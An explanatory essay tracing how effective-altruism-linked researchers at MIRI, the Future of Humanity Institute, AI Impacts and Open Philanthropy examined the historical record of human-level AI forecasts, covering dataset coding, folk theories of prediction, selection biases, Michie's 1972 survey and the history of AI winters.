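# How Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts studied past AI forecasts and hype

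## The overpromising argument and the first dataset, to 2012

An AI timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Computer scientists and futurists have published such forecasts since the 1950s. A common reply, the overpromising argument, is that current forecasts are probably too early because the field has a poor record. Its proponents say that early AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades, and that the field lost funding and confidence when the machines did not arrive. They add that current forecasts come from the same field and rest on much the same guesswork. Between 2012 and 2016, a small circle of researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources, tested this argument against the historical record.

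Four organisations took part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013, works on the dangers of advanced AI and funded the first collection of old forecasts. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts, a research project run by Katja Grace, later edited the collection and reanalysed it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how seriously to take the risks from AI. Its analyst Luke Muehlhauser had earlier run MIRI. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reports meeting the overpromising argument in roughly the form above and going back to the original sources to check it. Most of these people already took the prospect of advanced AI seriously, so their methods deserve close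 scrutiny, although the first of their papers strongly criticised the forecasters.

### The winters and the choice of comparison

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a version of the argument as early as 1965, in a RAND Corporation paper that likened AI research to alchemy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the pattern he claimed to see, in which initial success led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and it did. This modestly supports the argument. Dreyfus also had specific objections to the methods of the day, such as that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of ordinary language, and these may have been a better basis for his prediction than the track record was.

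The usual history includes two AI winters, periods when funding and confidence fell. The first supposedly ran from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued against ambitious work on machine intelligence in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. On this account, British support then collapsed and funders elsewhere began to scrutinize such work more closely. The second winter began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. Companies found they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules, and the market collapsed.

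The historian Thomas Haigh agrees in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that the second winter was real and lasted two decades. He rejects the first in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), in the same magazine. He points out that the AI group of the main American association of computer scientists grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill reported to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest, not money, and Haigh allows that the elite laboratories may have suffered. Still, if he is right, the record contains only one clear crash, and it followed disappointment with commercial software, which is at best indirect evidence about forecasts of human-level machines.

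The overpromising argument depends on a choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one. Armstrong and colleagues say that this method, called the outside view, improves accuracy in at least some fields, but that people rarely justify their choice of class beyond its general plausibility. That choice largely determines the conclusion. Current AI forecasts look too early if the class is old AI forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead classed AI with the many parts of computing that had improved exponentially, and concluded that AI would follow a similar curve. A third possible class is 1960s computing forecasts in general. Haigh observes that engineers eventually met and surpassed the over-optimistic predictions about graphics and databases, which would suggest that forecasters correctly predict the technology but expect it too early.

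Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, first wrote up the MIRI data in a 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. A commenter on the post used the term "reference class tennis" for the danger that people will pick whichever reference class gives the answer they already expect. As a partial remedy, Muehlhauser later suggested collecting old long-range forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers, to see whether they show the same pattern.

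### Turning statements into dates

Testing the overpromising argument required more than a handful of famous quotations, so Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). (Kaj Sotala worked at the institute.) They counted anything that constrains what one expects of the future as a prediction, so the 257 include conditional forecasts, plans for building an AI by scanning a brain, and philosophical arguments that AI is impossible. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

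Very few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. If someone gave a range, he took its midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one entry and used the median expert's date. Some people predicted only when a machine below human level, or far above it, would arrive. Armstrong didn't adjust those dates, because the list had few of either kind and roughly equal numbers of each.

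The midpoint rule is hard to apply to loosely worded forecasts. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later gave the example of two people who say that AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing. But if both spoke in 2000, the first statement yields 2100, while the second, read as a range that starts at once, yields 2050. Armstrong knew of the problem and read extracts from the sources to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or an end date. He and Sotala also put the data online and invited readers to make their own estimates.

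People who thought AI impossible gave no date, so they do not appear among the 95, and Armstrong notes in his post that this opinion was common in the early decades of computing. He also found no dated prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. The rule for surveys probably contributed to that, because a single median date hides the respondents who expected AI to take longest. In a 1973 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, which Muehlhauser describes, computer scientists split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. The early part of the dataset therefore leans towards optimists, regardless of what most researchers believed.

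### What the predictions looked like

Forecasts commonly differed by fifty years, and seven gave dates beyond 2100. Excluding those seven, Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, of 26 years. With that spread, many of the forecasts must be badly wrong no matter when AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two folk theories about how people choose a date. One is that AI is always about twenty years away. That date suits forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem relevant and too far off to be refuted during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory. They were more troubled by the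 similarity between the groups, which hinted that experts were guessing in the same way as everybody else. About a third of all the forecasts fell in this ten-year band, which is a noticeable cluster, but "always" overstates the pattern because the other two-thirds fell outside it.

Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, most of them from before the AI winter of the eighties and nineties. The distribution of how many years ahead they looked was similar to that of the other predictions. This is the paper's closest result to the overpromising argument, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it fairly likely that recent forecasts suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. In the blog post Armstrong went further, calling it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed, unbiased experts would produce the same distribution as their mistaken predecessors. He conceded that AI might really be close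 this time.

With only fifteen cases, however, Armstrong ran no formal statistical test, because he thought it would create a false sense of certainty. Resemblance to failed forecasts also can't prove that a forecast is wrong. If human-level AI does arrive, some of the people who said "twenty years" two decades earlier will have been right, and their forecasts will have looked just like the failures.

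The other folk theory is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It began with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that in a 1993 talk she compared the dates they predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every one of them. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named the law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog, The Technium. His own chart of predictions gave weaker support, with about half falling within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming everyone lives to 100.

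Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. The law implies that predictions cluster around the forecaster's expected death, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it. Kelly's formal wording is looser, requiring only that most hopeful predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. In an earlier count that accompanied the blog post and assumed everyone lives to 80, 31 predictions had AI arriving within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not.

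AI Impacts explains in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that the law is worth testing because it is an easily checked case of wishful thinking, and wishes are not evidence of when AI will come. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. The law may still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which could save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

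### Feedback, steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts before they examined the data. Psychologists who study expertise had found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well on repeated problems that can be broken into parts, provided that they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasting human-level AI, by contrast, concerns a single event involving a machine that nobody has built, and most forecasters get no feedback. They also lack a shared model that would let them trace a disagreement to a particular assumption. Everybody does expect errors, which is the one clear point in the task's favour.

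Forecasters could improve their predictions by breaking the problem into parts, or by making interim predictions that others can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number did neither and relied on intuition.

They also treated disagreement among experts as a reason to doubt their predictions. People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to lead to correct conclusions. When large groups with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training cannot be producing those conclusions. This argument seems right about individual forecasters, but it goes too far if it means ignoring the forecasts as a whole. Grace, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argued that a wide spread shows that many individual predictions are inaccurate, but not that the overall distribution is uninformative.

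The kind of progress AI needs also makes it hard to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games require a lot of creative work, yet publishers' release dates are seldom absurd, though often optimistic. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, follows a smooth curve because it averages the work of many engineers.

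Insight is harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. It was still unsolved in 2012, and mathematicians seldom tried to say when a proof would come. At most, they could infer from its age that it was probably not about to be solved. The arrival of AI could be even harder to predict, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody could list the ideas that AI was missing.

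Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nothing available in 2012 would have pointed to that date, so the example holds up. It does blur the distinction between insight and grind a little, since the insight came with help from a system that took an enormous amount of grind to build.

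The distinction between grind and insight weakens a popular argument about timelines, which predicts that AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second, and uses Moore's law to estimate the year. This argument assumes that AI requires only grind. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a forecast only from someone who had shown that no further insight was necessary. They thought proponents of whole brain emulation, which means simulating a scanned human brain on a computer, were among the few who had made that case convincingly.

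Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline "dramatically". For a forecast of 2040, that means giving more weight to both earlier and later dates, whereas someone convinced by the overpromising argument would only move the forecast later. The advice has outlasted one of the paper's headline findings, that expert predictions look just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction but maintained that the disagreement among experts, the failed predictions and the psychology of expertise were still reasons to doubt the forecasters.

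## AI Impacts re-examines the predictions, 2015 to 2016

When Grace published that correction, AI Impacts had been reworking the same data for more than a year. It released an edited version of the dataset in May 2015 (AI Impacts, 2015). Grace and her colleagues then used it to check common complaints about AI forecasts one by one.

### From 95 entries to 65

The original list of 95 mixed very different records. AI Impacts removed the survey results to study them separately. It also removed duplicates, including forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years. Grace (2015) noticed in *Michie and overoptimism* that Donald Michie's poll of computer scientists appeared twice, once under his own name and once under Firschein and Coles, who had mentioned it in a paper.

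AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes other entries that came from one-sided records. Ray Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in typed conversation, before 2029. The list included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also held several estimates of exactly 70 years. These came from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and only the "within 70 years" answers had become entries. If the question had been about 30 years, the same people would have supplied 30-year forecasts.

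AI Impacts dropped some entries that did not concern general AI and added a few forecasts it knew of, leaving 65 in total. Using Armstrong's own single-year estimates, the edits left the median date at 2030 and raised the mean from 2040 to 2046.

AI Impacts also replaced those single-year estimates with two measures. The "minimum probable year", or minPY, is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year", or maxIY, is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is still less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 on both measures. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker has not said when AI will arrive.

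The new rule gives "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" the same minPY, whereas Armstrong's midpoint rule put them fifty years apart. But someone who is sure that AI will exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even if they privately expect it in 2040. The dates therefore depend partly on which year a person happened to mention, so AI Impacts treats its minPY curve as an upper bound, with people expecting AI somewhat sooner than the curve suggests.

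The median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. Both means are 2067, but AI Impacts calls them "fairly meaningless" because of a few extreme dates. One forecast, made in 2012 for the year 3012, is enough to raise the average of some sixty dates by about fifteen years.

### Old forecasts against new

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares forecasts made before and after 2000 and finds that the two groups expected similar waits for AI. If forecasters had learned from the field's disappointments, the newer forecasts might have predicted longer waits. The share of forecasters expecting AI within any given number of years differs between the groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the wait it predicts is only 0.13. However, most of the forecasts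 were made within twenty years of one another, so they could hardly have shown a slow change in opinion.

The expected wait had stayed about the same for decades, which is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to what they saw. Muehlhauser, judging Grace's chart by eye, thought the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to it and anything later seems overconfident.

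AI Impacts thinks this evidence is weaker than it looks, since a sensible forecaster can also keep giving the same answer. Suppose someone believes that AI has about a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened so far. That person always expects a median wait of about 30 years. Twenty years without AI would leave the answer unchanged, and there would be nothing irrational about it. (Whether many forecasters reasoned like this is another matter.)

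Six of the 65 forecasts date from before 1980, and all six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. That calculation assumes the six forecasts were independent, which is doubtful for a field as small as early AI. Even so, the result is the best support for the overpromising argument in the edited data.

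### The 1972 survey

Michie's poll points the other way. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in Nature, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question asked how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the counts for the 63 answers:

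| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Medians of 20 to 40 years were common in the ten later surveys that AI Impacts compared with Michie's, and only two had longer medians. Grace pointed out in January 2015 that almost three quarters of Michie's respondents could still be right. She also noted that the 63 respondents far outnumbered all the other early forecasters on record.

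The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so a person who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If everyone picked the nearest option, the median respondent expected to wait at least 35 years, which is still no more optimistic than a typical modern survey. But if people read "50" as "within 50 years", someone who expected AI in 25 years would also have chosen it, and the true median could be anywhere between 20 and 50 years.

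Sotala tried to allow for this by sorting the other forecasts in the MIRI data into Michie's five categories. Michie's respondents still looked clearly more pessimistic. Sotala took this as modest evidence that mainstream experts expect AI later than people who volunteer predictions, but stressed that it was a single data point.

Little is known about how the poll was run. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie conducted it himself. Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for forecasting machine intelligence, and he offered the results as samples of subjective opinion. Of the respondents who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

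The six early statements and the 63 survey answers can both be accurate records. People who make public predictions tend to be more optimistic than people who answer a questionnaire. Opinion may also have changed, since by 1972 the field had existed for about 15 years without producing human-level AI. Grace thinks researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days but soon reached something like present-day views. On either explanation, it is wrong to say that AI researchers as a group have been promising human-level machines within twenty years since the 1950s.

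### Why failed forecasts look short

AI Impacts also found a flaw in the 2012 paper's argument that recent forecasts resemble the failed ones and probably share their faults. A forecast can fail only once its date has passed, and short-range forecasts reach their dates first, so any collection of failed forecasts will contain too many short-range ones.

A simplified history makes this clear. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 forecasters split evenly between predicting AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that by the end of 2010 no AI has arrived. The predicted dates are:

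| Forecast made in | 10-year forecast | 20-year forecast | 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |

By then, three 10-year forecasts, two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast have failed. Half of the failures are 10-year forecasts, although these make up only a third of all the forecasts. Someone who looked only at the failures would conclude that people used to be more optimistic, even though nobody in this history changed their views.

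Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed forecasts resembled the full set. In this example, that could happen only if newer forecasters behaved differently. The failures are in the ratio 3:2:1, while the nine forecasts in the table are split evenly. The ratios would match if forecasters in 2010 added six 10-year forecasts, three 20-year forecasts and no 30-year ones, for totals of nine, six and three. A close match between failed forecasts and all forecasts is therefore a sign that old and new forecasts differ, the reverse of what the paper inferred.

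AI Impacts remarks that if the old forecasts were bad, this would seem to be good news for current ones. But the newer forecasts in the example differ by being shorter, which will not reassure anyone who worries that forecasts are too optimistic. Fifteen failures are also too few to establish a close match. The direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence, and it shows little difference. AI Impacts accepts that if the earlier methods were unsuccessful, this similarity counts somewhat against the current ones.

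The size of the distortion depends on timing. If the groups of forecasters had been a century apart, the dates predicted in all the older forecasts would have passed and the distortion would disappear. In the MIRI data, the typical forecast was for about twenty years ahead and the forecasts were made over a span of about twenty years, so the distortion could be large.

### Optimists in the field and optimists in print

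AI Impacts found two biases it considered plausible and substantial. Both are forms of selection bias, in which the forecasts on record come disproportionately from people who expect AI early.

People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, especially in artificial general intelligence (AGI), where researchers try to build it directly. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median minPY was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows that the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. The median was about 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six people who fitted none of these categories, but both groups are too small for these figures to mean much.

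AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection bias produces a gap of up to roughly two decades between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Several biases, such as wishful thinking, could make AGI researchers too optimistic, and few obvious ones would make them too pessimistic, so the bias is probably no larger than the gap between the two groups. Part of that gap could come from other AI researchers being too pessimistic, but they are a much larger group, so losing a few optimists to AGI should hardly affect their average.

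This kind of selection distorts the overall picture only if some groups make forecasts more often than others, which they do. AGI researchers made almost a third of the forecasts since 2000. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half were of AGI researchers specifically.

Expertise could also explain the gap, since AGI researchers work closest to the problem and may see progress before others hear of it. Other AI researchers, being partly informed, would then fall between them and the public, which is roughly the order in the data. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered whether the shapes of the forecast curves could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers simply underestimate how long their own projects will take, their expected waits might all be some fraction of other researchers' waits.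 Selection should make their curve resemble the optimistic part of the other researchers' curve. If they know more, their forecasts might exclude certain dates or fall in a narrower band. With so few forecasts, all of these would look much the same on a graph. Grace found it hard to believe that selection had no effect, but she could not say how large the effect was.

The comparison also has practical problems. Grace's colleague Paul Christiano sorted the forecasters quickly, using his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and he probably already knew some of the dates they had predicted. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts earlier, which would explain some of the difference in predicted calendar years.

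The other bias comes from who chooses to publish predictions. AI Impacts gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later will have no reason to. People are also more likely to write about AI if they think it is close enough to worry about. This bias affects surveys less, because respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions.

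To estimate the effect, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people. Participants at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median of 2040, against 2033 for statements by AGI researchers. A 2005 survey of technology experts gave 2085, against 2062 for comparable statements. Some other surveys showed no clear difference, but in two of those cases the "comparable" statements covered about thirty years, so the survey result was very likely to fall within their range. AI Impacts first described the gap as "on the order of a decade" and elsewhere as less than a decade. The true gap may be larger, because a minPY taken from a public statement can be later than the year the speaker had in mind.

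### The misread column

These group differences seem to conflict with the 2012 finding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. Grace explained the discrepancy in May 2016. The public dataset had no column that separated experts from non-experts, but it did have one recording how each forecaster had reached a date, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 entries had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts.

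"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a judgement without explaining it, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who backed up a forecast with a model therefore counted as a non-expert. The researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups because they had explained some of their forecasts but not others.

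Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this had happened. Sotala said he had coded the data one way and a misunderstanding about its meaning had followed. He was embarrassed by the mistake but pleased that they had published the data, because that allowed Grace to find the mistake. By Grace's rough count, only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously on the wrong side and another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons, but that was enough to make the result useless as evidence about experts.

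Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the analysis. Armstrong instead regrouped the forecasts using AI Impacts' categories:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. The 13% for "others" is probably one person out of eight, so the contrast with that group is unreliable, and Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. He thought the new figures still supported one of his earlier impressions, that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away over other dates. The groups differ in the new figures, but we can't tell from them which group is right.

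### How far to trust the forecasts

In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, updated in June 2015, AI Impacts guessed that AI forecasts are less reliable than many kinds of prediction, "though still potentially fairly informative". It considered most of the popular objections to these forecasts weak, except for the selection biases.

AI Impacts took more seriously Armstrong and Sotala's point that experts tend to do badly on this kind of question, but it had not investigated how much worse that should make the forecasts. Grace (2015) added in *Update on all the AI predictions* that she had looked for the reasoning behind the dates and found only a little, so she suspected most were close to gut reactions.

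The forecasters may have been predicting different events. In interviews with two AI researchers, Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Those two events could be decades apart, and a one-line survey question would not have shown which one a forecaster meant.

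Grace did not trust the predictions "a huge amount", but expected them to be somewhat informative and saw few better sources. AI Impacts (2015) is slightly more favorable to the forecasters in an overview last updated in May 2023. It sees only weak evidence that AI predictions are less informative than those in "other messy fields", but acknowledges that it had never measured how accurate predictions in those fields are.

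## Muehlhauser's 2016 report for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it should adjust its AI timelines to correct for mistakes in past forecasts. AI Impacts had worked mainly from a spreadsheet of dates, but for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) studied the talks, books and magazine articles in which early researchers made their predictions. He also read or skimmed several histories of AI, and asked what he would have believed at the time if he had been making a forecast.

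Muehlhauser reported five impressions, and said he couldn't easily summarise all the evidence behind them. He thought hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate the most famous predictions of those years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The forecasts in the MIRI dataset come from a narrow set of people. He was unsure whether the critics of the 1960s would have persuaded him, although he guessed that Dreyfus would have.

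### The early forecasts in context

Some early AI forecasts were as overoptimistic as their reputation suggests. In a 1957 talk, the year after a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, though it took forty. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

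The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave dates, and kept revising them:

| Year | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that can design better machines, leading to an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | By 2000 |
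| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, so his expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. The two forecasts describe slightly different machines, but he seems to have learned from the lack of progress. The MIRI dataset as a whole doesn't show forecasters doing this.

Many of these people were optimistic because they thought chess contained the core of human intellect, so a program that mastered it would reveal principles that applied everywhere. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to copy it.

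The best-known prediction of the period is Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that Simon went straight on to discuss comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are relatively best at. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some unusual problems and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI.

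That reading is too generous, because comparative advantage determines who does which job even when one party is better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's own example. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both jobs.

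Simon made even bolder forecasts in the 1960 essay that Langlois examines, which is about whether machines would manage corporations. He expected machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He also wrote that it would be surprising if the brain's problem-solving abilities were still unmatched a decade later. He thought eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace. But Simon did wrongly predict human-level AI, if the term means matching people at intellectual work.

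Muehlhauser has a much better case against a quotation from Life magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at the time, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 still called the quotation "made up".

Darrach opens with what he presents as an eyewitness account of Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, searching an office corridor and pushing a ramp up against a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the laboratory was switching computers throughout Darrach's time there and never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions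 from Earth, but Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field, says the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Even without the quotation, Minsky's forecast was too early. He did write "within a generation" in 1967, which puts his forecast at roughly the 1990s instead of the 1970s. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977.

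Others were more cautious. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study which estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. He expected people to spend about 15 years before then working in close partnership with computers, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Most early publications on AI included no opinion on when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the timing. Michie's 1972 poll, the only expert survey from before 2005 that Muehlhauser knew of, fits that suggestion.

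### How the optimism ended

The historians Muehlhauser read broadly agree that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. Crevier writes that at the end of the 1970s intelligent machines seemed no closer than they had ten years earlier. Nilsson says researchers turned from general problem-solvers to specialised programs partly because general ones were "very hard" to build. When funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues not to repeat the mistake.

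Historians disagree about whether an AI winter came with this change of mind. Some say one began in about 1973, when the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA) reduced its support for AI and Lighthill published his report. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig place the "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had managed to translate general scientific text by machine, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had certain limits, and funding for that research almost disappeared.

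Nilsson, however, calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Haigh rejects the idea of a first AI winter altogether in a column in Communications of the ACM, and notes that nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference. The field had started with about ten people at Dartmouth.

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018), a scholar of science and technology, defends a view closer to the traditional story. On his account, the predictions that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell published in 1958 helped to win ARPA's support, and ARPA cut its funding when the promised machines failed to appear. Garvey quotes Moravec's recollection that researchers were caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" because they had promised too much in one proposal and felt they could not promise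 less in the next. Some then had contracts worth two million dollars a year cut to almost nothing.

Politics may explain part of the same cut. Haigh points out that in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance, because of Vietnam-era worries about the Pentagon's influence on universities. ARPA might have cut some of the money even if AI researchers had promised nothing. Moravec's account also concerns grant proposals, which may have promised something well short of human-level AI. Separating these causes would require comparing budgets year by year. Muehlhauser came across many funding figures in his reading but did not collect or analyse them, so we can't tell from his report what caused the winters.

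### Expert systems and the "AI winter"

By the early 1980s some companies were making money from expert systems. One program, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. Governments became interested after Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build intelligent computers, called the Fifth Generation project. Garvey describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo and then toured American universities warning about the threat it posed. Feigenbaum set out the threat in a 1983 book. Fear of Japan soon led DARPA to launch a billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative, at a time when promises about AI were no longer enough to win such funding.

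Muehlhauser thinks this boom had little to do with human-level AI. Crevier recalled a general feeling that broad AI might be many years away but narrow systems were coming soon. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing real machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

The MIRI dataset contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating computing power to the level of the brain, and none seems closely related to expert systems. The count is weak evidence by itself, because Muehlhauser found several other early forecasts that were missing from the dataset.

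Researchers were also worried about the boom while it was happening. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference panel on whether expectations had become too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for five years later, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had come to nothing, every startup had failed, and researchers were renaming their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some called this the "AI Winter".

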